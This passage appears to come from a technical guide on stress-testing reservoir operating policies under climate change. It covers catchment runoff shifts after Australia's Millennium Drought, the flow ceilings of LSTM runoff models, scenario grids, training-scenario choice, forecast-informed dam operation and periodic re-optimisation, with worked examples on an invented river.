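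Such a range covers only part of the uncertainty. If an analyst runs thirty climate models through one runoff model, the spread of results does not reflect errors in the runoff model. Analysts fit that model to past rain and flow, and so assume that the catchment will keep turning rain into runoff as it did then. DEECA warns that current approaches "tend to underestimate the reduction in future streamflow" because they do not adequately allow for changes in this relationship.

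Suppose that rainfall over the invented river drops for ten years and then returns to normal. A runoff model fitted to the old record will again predict the old average flow of 1,000 million cubic metres a year. If the drought has left the catchment yielding 20 per cent less water from the same rain, the actual flow will average 800 million. With 900 million promised each year, the simulated lake will gain 100 million in an average year while the actual lake loses 100 million.

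### Less runoff from the same rain

Something like this happened in southeastern Australia during the Millennium Drought, which lasted from 1997 to 2009 and affected more than 500,000 square kilometres. Rivers fell further than the lack of rain could explain. Petheram, Potter and colleagues, in *Towards better understanding of changes in rainfall-runoff relationships during the recent drought*, cite an estimate that streamflow dropped by 46 per cent across 34 unregulated catchments, and that lower annual rainfall accounted for 65 per cent of the drop. So this drift in input would have cut the flow by about 30 per cent. The causes of the other 16 percentage points could include changes in when the rain fell and changes in the catchments.

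Saft and colleagues (2015), in *The influence of multiyear drought on the annual rainfall-runoff relationship*, compared the relationship between annual rainfall and runoff before and during the drought. In about half the catchments, it had shifted significantly, so that a given amount of rain produced less runoff. Drier, flatter catchments with little forest were especially likely to shift. Many of them had been through individual years just as dry without responding this way.

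More troubling, many catchments had still not recovered years after the rain returned. In *Watersheds may not recover from drought*, Peterson, Saft and colleagues (2021) studied 161 catchments in Victoria with a hidden Markov model in which each unseen state has its own relationship between rain and runoff. Eight years into the drought, 51 per cent of the catchments had switched to a state of low runoff. Seven years after it ended, 37 per cent were still in such a state, and about four-fifths of those showed no sign of recovering. Changes in seasonal rainfall, land cover or gauging methods did not explain this. Some catchments had also shifted after a drought in 1983, but all of them eventually recovered, according to Monash Lens' *Uneven flow* (2021).

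Longer records have not overturned this finding. Using data up to 2023, DEECA reports that about a third of Victoria's catchments still produce less runoff from a given amount of rain, despite several wet years. In *Comparing drivers of hydrological shifts across regions*, Campion, Fowler and colleagues (2026) applied Peterson's method over a wider area of eastern Australia and found that 129 of 254 catchments had shifted and that 45 of those 129 had recovered.

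They also studied the southwest of the country, where the relationship between rain and runoff changed long after the climate did. Rainfall there began to decline in the mid-1970s, and the inflow to municipal dams fell by more than half, but the relationship held until about 2000. It then shifted in 34 of 54 catchments, and only 3 recovered. Rainfall has not returned to its old level, so nobody knows whether the others would recover if it did. An analyst who checked a runoff model there in 1995 could have found that it had stayed accurate through twenty years of drying.

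### Competing explanations

Fowler, Peel and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining changes in rainfall–runoff relationships during and after Australia's Millennium Drought*, compared 24 possible explanations with the timing and location of the shifts. They judged three plausible, ten inconsistent with the evidence and eleven somewhere in between. The three plausible explanations fit together. For over a decade, groundwater kept draining from the hillslopes with too little rain to replace it. The unsaturated ground above the water table grew thicker, which slowed the refilling of groundwater and gave plants more opportunity to take up the water. With the water table lower, springs dried up, and valley floors that had been wet enough to shed rain into the streams absorbed it instead.

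This explains why shorter droughts did less damage and why the effect outlasted the drought. But Fowler and colleagues inferred it from patterns across a large region, with few groundwater measurements from the uplands, and they call their methods blunt.

The main dispute is over small private dams on farms. Fowler and colleagues thought them too few and too small to have caused the shifts. Zheng, Peña-Arancibia and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing hydrological shifts in drought-affected catchments across the Murray-Darling Basin*, modelled 123 catchments and concluded that lower rainfall and growing farm-dam storage were the primary causes of reduced runoff during and after the drought. The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Zheng and colleagues were explaining the whole loss of runoff, and nobody disputes that most of it was due to lower rainfall. Their model also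 divided the loss among only rainfall, evaporation, vegetation and farm dams, so it could have attributed some of the effect of falling groundwater to the dams.

Hydrologists also disagree about where the missing water went. Peterson and colleagues found that evaporation and plants were returning a larger share of the rain to the air. Other work that DEECA cites found that the total volume returned hardly changed during the drought. Both can be true while rain is scarce, because the same volume is a larger share of less rain. But if the volume stayed the same once normal rain returned, the usual amount would be left for rivers and groundwater, so low flows could continue only while the depleted ground refilled.

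The cause affects how to build a simulator. If it is groundwater, the runoff model needs an underground store that takes many years to empty and refill. If it is farm dams, the model needs their number and capacity, and a forecast of how many more dams farmers will build.

Adding the drought years to the fitting data does not solve the problem. Trotter, Saft and colleagues (2021), in *"Naïve" inclusion of diverse climates in calibration is not sufficient*, fitted five common runoff models to 155 Victorian catchments, with and without the drought years. Including them raised the median score during the drought by an average of only 0.012 on the Kling-Gupta scale, where 1 is perfect. That closed about 2 per cent of the gap to models fitted to the drought alone, and the models still overestimated the flow. This should have been an easy test, because the models had already been fitted to those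 years.

Changing a model's structure can do more. DEECA reports that standard annual models performed poorly in the Wimmera region of western Victoria. They simulated the flow well only after researchers changed them to let evaporation draw down the stored water and to let the stores become disconnected from the river.

### Neural networks beyond their training data

Many hydrologists now simulate runoff with a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a neural network that processes daily weather in sequence and carries a set of numbers forward as its memory. Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), in *Using LSTMs for climate change assessment studies on droughts and floods*, trained a single network on many US catchments so that it would learn varied behaviour. There is a good case for using such a network in a changing climate, because a drying river may come to resemble one in the training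 data that was always dry. Such networks had also already outperformed the leading conventional models, even in catchments that were used to fit those models but left out of the network's training.

Floods expose a weakness in the design. Each of an LSTM's n internal outputs, h, lies between −1 and 1, and the simulated flow is a weighted sum of them:

flow = b + w(1)h(1) + w(2)h(2) + … + w(n)h(n)

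Once training has fixed the weights w and the constant b, the simulated flow cannot exceed b + |w(1)| + |w(2)| + … + |w(n)|, however hard it rains.

Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, calculated this ceiling for LSTMs trained on 196 Swiss catchments, then simulated extreme storms to see how close the predicted flow came to it. They compared the LSTMs with a hybrid model, in which a network sets the parameters of a conventional runoff model that conserves water. The table gives flows in millimetres a day over the catchment.

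| Model | Training data | Ceiling | Highest simulated flow | Largest flow in training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 64 internal outputs | Swiss | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| LSTM, 256 internal outputs | Swiss | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| LSTM, 256 internal outputs | Swiss and US | 194 | 110 | 299 |
| Hybrid | Swiss | None | 144 | 183 |

A larger network and wider training data both helped, but no LSTM could reproduce the largest flood in its own training data. The smallest LSTM's predicted flow stayed at 60 millimetres a day even when Baste and colleagues fed it 1,000 millimetres of rain a day for several days. In the three catchments with the most runoff, they replaced a one-day storm expected once in 50 years with one expected once in 300 years. This raised rainfall by 39 per cent, the hybrid model's peak flow by 51 per cent and the LSTM's by 6 per cent. The LSTM's response is not believable, because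 in real catchments a larger share of the rain usually runs off as the ground becomes saturated.

This did not show up in ordinary test scores. On normal test years, the LSTM did better than the hybrid, with a median Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (another score on which 1 is perfect) of 0.84 against 0.79.

LSTMs do better in tests on real floods. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, withheld the largest events from training. Baste and colleagues report that, on the most extreme of these events, the LSTM beat one of two conventional models and was only slightly worse than the other. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation*, used the same set-up and found the hybrid model slightly better than the LSTM, whose simulated extremes clustered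 below the largest observed ones.

The design storms are also flawed, because Baste and colleagues changed the rain without changing the temperature or sunshine to match. This mismatch cannot explain the ceiling, which follows from the arithmetic. The researchers suspect the training more than the network itself, since very large floods are rare and a network that fits them closely may do worse on ordinary days. Giving floods more weight improves the peaks but somewhat reduces overall accuracy.

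Physical constraints do not fully solve the problem either. Frame and colleagues' results indicate that forcing an LSTM to conserve water is not enough to make it extrapolate well. In four Swiss catchments, the hybrid's error grew steadily over the test period, apparently because its fixed water balance prevented it from correcting a mismatch between measured rain and flow.

For droughts, the length of the network's memory matters more than the ceiling. Baste and colleagues' LSTM calculates each day's flow from the previous 365 days of weather. Given the same 365 days, it simulates the same flow after thirteen dry years as after thirteen wet ones, so it cannot reproduce what happened in Victoria. Doubling the window to 730 days did not improve its score, but five years of test data would show little of the benefit of a ten-year memory.

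A warmer climate also takes a network outside its training data. In the past, high temperatures coincided with summer, snowmelt and dry spells, so a network can predict well without separating these effects. *Capabilities of Deep Learning Models on Learning Physical Relationships* (2021) describes an LSTM that still produced river flow after researchers removed all the precipitation, and this flow still responded to warmer and colder years. Groundwater can keep a real river running for a while without rain, but it would not supply snowmelt. *Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models* cites earlier studies in which LSTMs gave unexpected results under long-term climate shifts.

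### What to check

The easiest first check is the water balance. Over several decades, average rainfall minus average runoff should roughly equal what evaporates. In most catchments, this difference should therefore lie between zero and the potential evapotranspiration, which is the amount that would evaporate if the ground were always wet. The simulated river should also eventually run dry if the model is given no rain or snow.

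The analyst should then run the simulator on the actual rain of recent years and check whether it increasingly overestimates the flow. Suppose the invented catchment had 30 normal years and then 13 years with 20 per cent less runoff, and that rainfall explains three-quarters of the variation in annual inflow. A one-sided test at the 5 per cent level would detect the loss about 99 per cent of the time if it allowed for rainfall, and 64 per cent of the time if it used inflow alone.

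To check the response to warming alone, the analyst can add 3°C to each day's temperature and leave the rain unchanged. Snow should melt earlier. Where there is little snow, annual runoff should fall by no more than the increase in potential evapotranspiration. If warming raises potential evapotranspiration from 1,100 to 1,180 millimetres a year and simulated runoff falls by 150 millimetres, the simulator has probably learned an association with temperature that won't hold in a warmer climate.

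For floods, the analyst should increase the largest storm in the training data by 10, 25, 50 and 100 per cent and confirm that, once the ground is wet, the flow keeps rising at least in proportion to the rainfall. If the model is an LSTM, the ceiling on its predicted flow is also worth calculating and comparing with the flood that the dam's spillway must pass. If the policy relies on forecasts from an AI weather model, those forecasts need a similar test on storms larger than any in that model's training data.

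For droughts, the equivalent is to simulate thirteen dry years followed by average rain. If simulated runoff always returns to its old level within a year or so, the simulator's design rules out a lasting shift. The synthetic weather needs checking too. For Maryborough, a town in Victoria, researchers estimated how much water the supply system could deliver each year while keeping restrictions rare. The actual climate record for 1900 to 2020 gave 1,224 million litres, but the median of 1,000 synthetic versions of the same period was 1,719 million. DEECA says the difference arose partly because the generator has limitations and partly because most of the synthetic versions contained no drought as severe as the Millennium Drought.

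Finally, the agency should run the same policy through runoff models that differ in structure. Agreement between models is weak evidence if they all omit the same process. Trotter and colleagues' five models had between one and five water stores and between 4 and 15 parameters, and all of them overestimated the drought flows. A more useful set would include a conventional model, one with a slow groundwater store and a learned one. Differences in predicted flow are acceptable if the policy meets its limits in all three. If the policy passes with the conventional model but fails with the groundwater one, the agency should calculate the perfect-foresight benchmark in the groundwater model before retraining, to check whether the target can be met there at all.

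## Testing the policy in simulated futures

Once the simulator has passed its checks, the agency must choose what weather or inflows to run through it. It can take them from climate models or generate its own by changing the statistics of the past record. It's worth using both methods, because each can reveal problems that the other misses.

### Futures from climate models

The main advantage of climate projections is that they keep weather and streamflow consistent across basins. In a warm winter, for example, rain replaces snow in neighbouring basins at the same time, and all the rivers peak early. Cohen, Zeff and Herman (2021), in *How do the properties of training scenarios influence the robustness of reservoir operating policies*, used projections because synthetic generators have difficulty reproducing such links across several basins. In their 97 projections for northern California,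 average annual flow by the end of the century ranges from about half to about one and a half times the historical value, although snowpack declines in every projection.

Climate projections come from whatever models the world's climate centres have built, so a collection of them is not a random sample of possible futures. Because some of these models share components, agreement among ten of them may be much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent models. The collection may also omit futures in which the policy would fail.

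Chance is another problem, because a climate model started from slightly different initial conditions produces different wet and dry years. On the invented river, a thirty-year average has a standard error of about 55 million cubic metres, so the averages from two runs of the same model with the same emissions would typically differ by about 8 per cent of mean flow. With only one run from each model, an analyst can't tell whether a difference of that size comes from chance or from differences between the models.

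Repeated runs help to separate the two. *Designing Resilient Multipurpose Reservoir Operation Policies in Presence of Internal Climate Variability* (Upadhyay and Bhatia, 2025) used 49 runs for each of two emissions scenarios to design policies for the Sardar Sarovar Dam in India. Optimising over all the runs together gave a supply reliability of 100 per cent for households, 59 per cent for irrigation and 27 per cent for industry. An average of the three would have hidden these differences.

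Okkan combined five climate models, two emissions scenarios, two downscaling methods and seven runoff models to produce 140 projections for the Tahtali reservoir in western Turkey. With a full set of combinations, an analyst can vary one component at a time and see how much the result changes.

### Futures from a grid of changes

Decision scaling identifies the conditions in which a reservoir policy fails before consulting climate projections. The analyst fits a weather or streamflow generator to the record, then changes its statistics in regular steps, for example lowering the mean by 0, 10 and 20 per cent and raising the standard deviation by 0, 25 and 50 per cent. Each combination is one cell of a grid. The analyst generates many sequences for each cell, runs the policy on all of them and marks the cells where it misses its target. The analyst then checks which cells the climate projections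 fall in.

This order of work has practical benefits. With hundreds of sequences in a cell, chance has little effect on the result. When a new generation of climate models comes out, the analyst can plot the new projections on the old grid without rerunning the policy. The grid can also cover conditions outside the range the models project.

Its weakness is that it tests only the changes the analyst thought to include. A grid that varies only the annual mean and variability can't show that the policy fails when snow melts a month early. Some cells may also combine changes that no real climate would produce together, such as much hotter summers with an unchanged snowpack.

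Slow natural swings in inflow are also easy to leave out. *Reservoir performance and dynamic management under plausible assumptions*, a study based on the Angat Dam in the Philippines, simulates inflows for 2008 to 2047 by combining year-to-year noise, swings lasting decades and a steady trend. Varying the size of the swings and the trend separately is a good idea for any reservoir, because a policy that can handle either alone may fail when a long dry swing coincides with a downward trend.

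### Finding the conditions for failure

A table can show the pattern in the failures when an analyst varies two kinds of change, but with eight the analyst needs a computer to find it. In a method called scenario discovery, the analyst labels each simulated future a pass or a failure and records its properties, such as mean inflow, snowmelt date and demand. A search algorithm then looks for a simple rule that picks out the failures. One common algorithm starts with all the futures and repeatedly trims a thin slice from the edge of one property's range, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining futures.

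Suppose a policy fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, and the search returns the rule "mean inflow below 900 million cubic metres and snowmelt at least three weeks early". If 180 futures fit the rule and 150 of them are failures, the rule is right 83 per cent of the time and covers 75 per cent of the failures, leaving 50 unexplained. The analyst should check the rule on new futures, because a search over many properties sometimes finds a pattern by chance. The search also can't find a cause that nobody recorded.

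If a policy uses forecasts, the properties should include forecast quality. In *Influence of Subseasonal-to-Annual Water Supply Forecasts on Many-Objective Water System Robustness*, Semmendinger and Steinschneider studied how forecast lead time and skill affect a policy's robustness when future conditions are deeply uncertain.

### Which futures to train on

A policy can also be trained on these simulated futures, and the choice of training futures affects how well it performs in the others. Cohen and colleagues tested this on a model of three Californian reservoirs, Shasta, Oroville and Folsom, which together hold about 11 billion cubic metres.

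Their policies kept the form of the existing rules and had 34 adjustable numbers. California classifies each year as one of five types, from wet to critically dry. For each of the three reservoirs in each type of year, one number set how cautiously to read the snowmelt forecast and another limited how far operators could cut releases to save water, making 30 in total. Three more moved the date when each reservoir could start to refill, and the last set how cautiously to classify the year. The search had five aims: avoiding releases above levee capacity, keeping water in storage at the end of September, sending water out through the Sacramento-San Joaquin Delta, exporting water to the south, and generating hydropower. Because these aims conflict, each search produced a set of policies with different trade-offs.

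Cohen and colleagues described each of the 97 projections by its average runoff, its snowpack and its baseline regret for 2070 to 2100. Baseline regret is their term for the gap in performance between the current rule and perfect foresight in one scenario, measured over all five aims together. In a future so dry that no operator could do much better, the current rule fails but still has low regret.

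A clustering algorithm sorted the projections into 25 with high regret, 33 wet ones with low regret and 39 dry ones with low regret. Cohen and colleagues split each group at random, which gave 50 projections for training and 47 for testing. They trained on seven combinations of the groups and scored each resulting set of policies in each test scenario as

robustness = improvement on the current rule / improvement possible with perfect foresight

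A score of 1 means the policies did as well as perfect foresight. The table shows which training sets came out best.

| Test scenarios | Training sets with the best results |
|---|---|
| High regret (12) | High regret alone; all 50 scenarios |
| Low regret, wet (16) | High regret plus wet |
| Low regret, dry (19) | Dry alone; high regret plus dry |
| All 47 | No clear winner, but high regret alone and all 50 both beat the sets with only low-regret scenarios |

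Comparing the 13 high-regret training scenarios with the 37 low-regret ones best isolates the effect of regret, because the two sets covered similar ranges of runoff and snowpack. The high-regret set produced more robust policies despite being smaller, both in the wet test and across all 47 scenarios. Changing the rule improves results little in a low-regret future, so training on such futures presumably gives the search little guidance. But high-regret scenarios alone weren't best in every test. In the wet test, adding wet scenarios helped and adding dry ones hurt, so it still matters whether the training futures resemble the one that occurs.

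The robust policies generally let the reservoirs refill earlier, used the forecasts cautiously and held back some water in May and June to replace the later snowmelt that would no longer arrive. Those trained with dry scenarios also cut releases more in dry years.

Training on the 13 high-regret scenarios took 9,733 hours of computing, including the perfect-foresight runs needed to identify them, compared with 24,500 hours for all the training scenarios. An agency could use the time saved to run more tests.

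The results should be read cautiously because most of the differences between training sets were not statistically significant on the full set of 47 test scenarios. Comparing seven sets with one another in both directions takes 42 tests, and at the 5 per cent level about two would be significant by chance alone. The high-regret scenarios were also more varied than the others, mainly because of a few outliers, and Cohen and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the scenarios' value. Related climate models could also appear in both the training and test sets.

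The scores count only policies that beat the current rule in every test scenario, which is a more serious problem for anyone approving a policy. Cohen and colleagues removed some policies that looked better on average because they did worse than the current rule in at least one scenario. This is a sensible way to compare training sets, but it uses the test results to pick the policies, so an agency that copies the method needs another set of futures to test the policy it chooses.

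Other researchers choose training scenarios by similarity. *Stochastic multi-objective optimization for flood control in multi-reservoir systems* (Argoubi and Mili, 2025) used clustering to reduce 1,000 generated inflow scenarios for five reservoirs in Tunisia's Medjerda basin to ten representative ones. Compared with using the full set, optimisation was 6.7 times faster, but performance was 6 to 7 per cent worse. More than 93 per cent of the simulated scenarios met both the storage and the flood limits. Because each representative scenario is typical of its group, the ten may leave out the rare flood that causes most of the damage. The analyst should examine the failures among the other 990 scenarios before relying on the reduced set.

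### Imperfect forecasts and larger floods

Testing a policy that acts on forecasts requires simulated forecasts as well as simulated river flows. The usual test data are hindcasts, which forecasters make by running today's forecasting system on past dates. There is only one set of hindcasts for each past flood, so a policy may do well because the forecast for that flood happened to be good.

Synthetic forecasts get around this. In *Synthetic ensemble forecasts*, Brodeur, Taylor and colleagues (2025) developed statistical methods that imitate the errors of real hindcasts, and judged the methods by the reservoir storage and releases that result from using them. An analyst can then produce many different forecasts of the same flood, each about as good as a real forecast, or forecasts of floods that never happened.

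Taylor and colleagues used them in a 2026 study of Lake Oroville that compared three policies. Each policy starts from an ensemble forecast, a set of possible inflow sequences for the next 14 days.

The first policy uses a risk curve, which sets the maximum acceptable risk for each day ahead. The risk is the share of sequences in which the lake would rise above its limit if operators released nothing. In the version Taylor and colleagues used in their earlier work on 14 reservoirs, the curve is zero for the nearest days and rises for later ones. If the risk is above the curve, the policy releases just enough water to bring it down to the curve.

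The second policy re-optimises every day. A program plans releases for the whole forecast period, with penalties for coming close to a spill and for drawing the lake too low. Operators carry out only the first release of the plan, and the program makes a new plan when the next forecast arrives, as Herman (2025) explains with the example of Oroville's 1997 flood. The third policy is a simple guide curve based on total forecast inflow over the next one to five days.

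Taylor and colleagues scaled up the floods of 1986, 1997, 2006 and 2017 to the sizes expected once in 100, 200 and 300 years. They measured how much empty space each policy needed to pass these floods safely, using the original hindcasts and 100 sets of synthetic forecasts.

Daily re-optimisation did well at every flood size with the original hindcasts. CW3E reports that with synthetic forecasts, the space it needed varied much more than under the other two policies. Because it makes the fullest use of forecasts, errors in them affect it more. The guide curve was less sensitive to errors but needed more space than the other two. The most robust policies were risk curves trained on synthetic forecasts, which suggests that those trained on hindcasts had partly fitted the errors of a single forecast history.

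For floods smaller than the 300-year flood, nearly all the forecast-based policies needed much less empty space than Oroville keeps now. But the weight that set how strongly a policy avoided flood risk often mattered more than the type of policy. Results differed among the four floods even when all were scaled to the 200-year size, so a storm's shape and timing matter as well as its volume.

This is a stronger test than replaying the record, and it shows why an agency should look at the worst few of the 100 results when sizing the flood space, rather than rely on one set of forecasts. The test still assumes that forecasts of future storms will be about as good as forecasts of past ones, because the synthetic forecasts have the same skill as the hindcasts. An analyst who doubts that can repeat the test with larger synthetic errors.

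### Learned policies in changed conditions

Even a good policy can give only limited help in a long drought. In *Projections of future hydrological drought in a reservoir-regulated region*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated reservoirs in China's upper Hanjiang basin under climate projections, using both optimised policies and a machine-learning model trained to reproduce past operation. Operating the reservoirs helped in short droughts but had little effect on long ones. This is expected from the mass balance, because a reservoir can only move water from one time to another.

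There is less evidence on how reinforcement learning copes with changed inflows, and some of these policies perform poorly even before the inflows change. *MORL4Water* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) tested several general-purpose reinforcement-learning algorithms on models of the Nile, with four objectives, and the Susquehanna, with six. Most did worse than an evolutionary policy search designed for reservoirs, especially with more objectives. A reinforcement-learning policy that fails a stress test may therefore just be badly trained, so the analyst should first check its score in unchanged conditions.

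A policy can also earn a high training reward while breaking operating limits. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Reservoir Operation and Flood Risk Mitigation* reports that, in tests at South Korea's Soyang River Dam, the policy with the highest reward broke the flood-control limits six times, while the others broke them once each. Stress tests should judge policies by how often they break the agency's own limits, not by their reward.

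### A stress test on the invented river

The agency should freeze the policy before the test and first run it under unchanged conditions to get a reference score. It then chooses which conditions to vary by asking how this particular reservoir could fail. For a supply reservoir, these would include the mean, variability and persistence of inflow, and if the reservoir depends on snow, the timing of inflow as well.

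The analyst should run the new policy, the current rule and the perfect-foresight benchmark on the same sequences in each cell, so that differences in their results aren't due to luck in the sequences. The analyst should also widen the grid until the new policy fails, to find its limits.

A six-year sequence can illustrate the method. Annual inflows are 1,240, 800, 760, 800, 1,480 and 920 million cubic metres, with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 300. The lake starts full at 500 million, and the agency has promised to deliver 900 million a year. Under the full-delivery policy, the agency supplies 900 million whenever enough water is available. Under the rationing policy, it cuts deliveries to 750 million in any year that starts with less than 400 million in the lake.

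The analyst lowers the mean by subtracting the same amount from every year. Multiplying each year's departure from the mean by 1.25 raises the variability by 25 per cent. Each cell of the table gives the worst year's delivery as a percentage of the promise under full delivery, rationing and perfect foresight, in that order. A value below 80 counts as a failure.

| Mean inflow | Variability unchanged | Variability up 25% | Variability up 50% |
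|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 / 83 / 100 | 100 / 83 / 100 | 82 / 83 / 94 |
| 900 | 84 / 83 / 95 | 72 / 83 / 89 | 67 / 67 / 83 |
| 800 | 67 / 68 / 84 | 61 / 61 / 78 | 56 / 56 / 72 |

In the middle cell, the inflows become 1,200, 650, 600, 650, 1,500 and 800 million. The full-delivery policy leaves 250 million in the lake after the second year, empties it in the third and can supply only 650 million in the fourth. The rationing policy cuts deliveries to 750 million in the third year, which leaves just enough to supply the same amount in the fourth.

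Rationing passes in five cells and full delivery in four, but rationing also cuts deliveries by a sixth in years when the lake would have lasted without the cuts. In two cells, both policies fail but perfect foresight passes, so a better policy or better indicators might help there. In the two driest and most variable cells, even perfect foresight fails, so the agency would have to promise less or find more water.

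The grid also gives a rough timetable. If the mean falls by 5 million cubic metres a year, it reaches the middle row's value in twenty years and the bottom row's in forty. At a review after ten years, the mean would be 950 million cubic metres, between the first two rows. If variability might also have risen by then, the agency should add a row at 950.

Putting the same six years in a different order would move the boundary, so a real test would run several hundred ten-year sequences in each cell and report the share that include a failure. It would also repeat the runs near the boundary with a second runoff model. If the boundary shifts by a whole row, the choice of runoff model matters as much as the choice of policy.

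### The scenario set is also a guess

A sceptic can object that these tests replace one guess about the future with a few hundred. Analysts choose the climate models, the range of the grid and the steps within it, so a policy may pass in 90 per cent of the scenarios only because the chosen scenarios are easy.

Defenders of stress testing reply that they are not forecasting. The table shows that the full-delivery policy fails in the simulated reservoir if mean inflow drops to 900 and variability rises by 25 per cent. This result doesn't depend on how likely that change is or how many other scenarios are added to the grid. Such methods belong to decision-making under deep uncertainty, a field that deals with choices where experts can't agree on the probabilities. RAND has proposed using these methods for forecast-informed reservoir operation during floods.

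The reply is a good reason to report where a policy fails instead of the percentage of scenarios it passes. But the boundary still depends on the simulator and on the changes that the analyst chose to vary. The agency also needs some view of how likely a 20 per cent drop in flow is before it can decide whether to pay for protection against it. Decision scaling postpones that judgement until the agency knows which probabilities matter. For the full-delivery policy, the agency needs to know how likely the mean is to fall below about 900, and it can ask climate scientists that without asking them for a complete forecast.

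The reply doesn't work for training. Policy search usually maximises the average score over the training scenarios, as Cohen and colleagues' did, so the more common a kind of scenario is in the set, the more weight it gets. Training only on high-regret scenarios gives no weight to any future except those in which the current rule does much worse than it could. That may be a sensible precaution, but the agency should record it as a choice about weights. It should then check how much performance the policy loses in the futures the agency considers most likely.

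## Choosing between a fixed policy and one that updates

The choice of training futures matters so much because a fixed policy is trained only once. If the agency updates the policy while using it, it can start with a rough guess about the river and correct that guess as measurements come in. But the agency then has to test the update procedure as well as the first policy, because later policies will be trained on data nobody has yet.

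The table lists the options in order of how much changes after the policy enters service.

| Option | What changes in service | What the agency must test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy trained for a wide range of futures | Nothing | The policy, across the whole range |
| Fixed rule that uses forecasts | The forecasts | The rule, with realistic forecast errors, and again whenever the forecasting system changes |
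| Re-optimisation at set intervals | The policy's parameters, on known dates | The interval, the span of data used for fitting, and the fitting program |
| Re-optimisation after a trigger | The parameters, on dates nobody knows in advance | All of that, plus the indicators and thresholds |
| Continuous learning | The parameters, all the time | The learning algorithm, and the limits on how far it can move the policy |

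### Fixed rules and forecasts

A fixed policy can still respond to a changing river. Herman and colleagues distinguish open-loop plans, which set every action in advance by date, from closed-loop policies, whose actions depend on what operators observe. A rule that cuts deliveries when the lake is low will cut them more often as the river dries, even though the rule stays the same. In this way, the rationing policy in the earlier stress test coped with five of the nine combinations of mean and variability.

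The drawback is that some of the caution turns out to be unnecessary, as when that policy makes cuts in years when the lake would have lasted without them. Herman and colleagues see a similar problem in robust planning, which tends to favour static measures that an agency adopts early and can lead to costly overdesign of infrastructure.

Better information reduces the need for caution. Cohen, Zeff and Herman (2020) tested two changes in a model of northern California's reservoirs. They let the flood-control curve vary with conditions and revised the method for forecasting runoff from snowpack. Together, these changes removed most of the problems that shrinking snowpack caused across their climate scenarios, without new infrastructure.

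Even poor long-range forecasts can also help. For Lake Ontario, Semmendinger and Steinschneider trained policies on forecasts with four lead times and two levels of skill, then tested some of them in stable and changing climates. Policies that used 12-month forecasts were the most robust. Training on noisy long-range forecasts gave more robust policies than training on perfect ones, apparently because a policy trained on perfect forecasts can overfit to the historical record. When several forecasts are available, a program can learn which ones to use while it learns the policy. *Reinforcement Learning of Multi Timescale Forecast Information for Designing Operating Policies* (2025) found this approach feasible and beneficial.

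Daily re-optimisation of releases also counts as a fixed policy. *California reservoir network optimization with daily ensemble hydrologic forecasts* (Herman, 2025) applies it to a statewide model, partly because high-flow events provide 30 to 50 per cent of California's annual water supply. The program makes a new plan every day, but the costs it minimises and its model of the reservoirs stay the same until someone changes them. If demand grows by a fifth, the program will still use the old demand figure, even if its storm forecasts improve.

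### Forecast-informed operation at real dams

The approach has gone furthest into routine use at Lake Mendocino, under the reservoir's new manual. The case for trying it rested partly on bad luck with the weather. In PPIC's *Operating dams to better manage big storms*, a 2021 interview from a Californian policy institute, an expert recalls that operators followed the standard rules and released water after the second of two large storms; the next year was the driest on record.

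Researchers have since studied much larger dams. According to UC San Diego's *New report shows forecast informed reservoir operations can increase resilience to floods*, the largest assessment so far covered Lake Oroville and New Bullards Bar, also in northern California. It found that forecasts, combined with a planned second spillway at New Bullards Bar, could improve flood protection. The spillway matters because a forecast is of little use if operators can't release the water in time. The assessment relied on historical forecasts, storage and river flows, so its evidence is about what operators could have done and is weaker than evidence from years of actual operation.

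The reservoir must also be able to refill. CW3E reports that in the Oroville stress test, the forecast-based policies never drew the lake down by more than a modest part of the inflow still to come that year, so it could refill even after forecasts that were too high. Other reservoirs have less reliable inflow late in the season. In *Characterizing Watershed Responses and Reservoir Operational Flexibilities*, Albano (2026) assessed 32 reservoirs in California and western Nevada and found less room for flexible operation in snow-dominated basins than in the rain-dominated basins used in the pilot studies. Warming will reduce that room further. Forecasts therefore seem to help least in some of the basins where the timing of inflow is changing most, and Albano expects those basins to also need other measures.

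Tom Corringham and Denali Pinto estimate that forecast-informed operation could provide California with extra water worth $100 million to $200 million a year, according to Environmental News Network's *Study* (2026). Small operators may miss out on these gains because, according to OpenEI's *Supporting adoption of advanced forecast informed reservoir operations tools*, they seldom use the advanced tools that large agencies have their own teams to run.

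### Re-optimising at set intervals

The simplest way to update a policy is to refit it every few years on recent data. *Continuous re-optimization of reservoir policies as an adaptation to climate change* (2022) tested this for the reservoirs of California's Sacramento-San Joaquin basin, using an ensemble of climate projections. The researchers re-optimised each reservoir's rule every 1 to 20 years, using the latest 5 to 50 years of observations. They scored each rule only on the years between its fitting and the next, which were not in its training data. Water supply was more reliable under the re-optimised rules than under the historical rule.

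For each reservoir, they looked for the interval and window that best balanced adapting quickly against adapting correctly. The invented river shows why the two conflict. Suppose the agency estimates mean inflow from its latest window of years and uses the estimate for the next five years. The table gives the estimate's root-mean-square error, in million cubic metres, in the middle year of those five.

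| Window | River unchanged | River falling by 5 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 134 | 136 |
| 10 years | 95 | 102 |
| 20 years | 67 | 92 |
| 30 years | 55 | 103 |
| 50 years | 42 | 144 |

A few unusual years can skew a short window, while a long window includes years that no longer represent the river. If the river's flow is falling, the best window is about 18 years, or about 22 if φ is 0.3. If the river hasn't changed, the longest window is always best. The agency doesn't know which case applies, so 20 or 30 years is a reasonable compromise.

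How often the agency refits matters less, unless it refits very rarely. With a 20-year window on the falling river, refitting every year instead of every five years reduces the error only from 92 to 85, but refitting every twenty years raises it to about 120.

The interval and window are also fitted parameters. If an analyst tries many combinations and keeps the best, its score will overstate its performance for the same reason that the score of the best of twenty policies does. The agency therefore must replay the whole procedure on each scenario in a further set that was not used to choose the combination. At every simulated update, the fitting program must use only data from the years up to that date.

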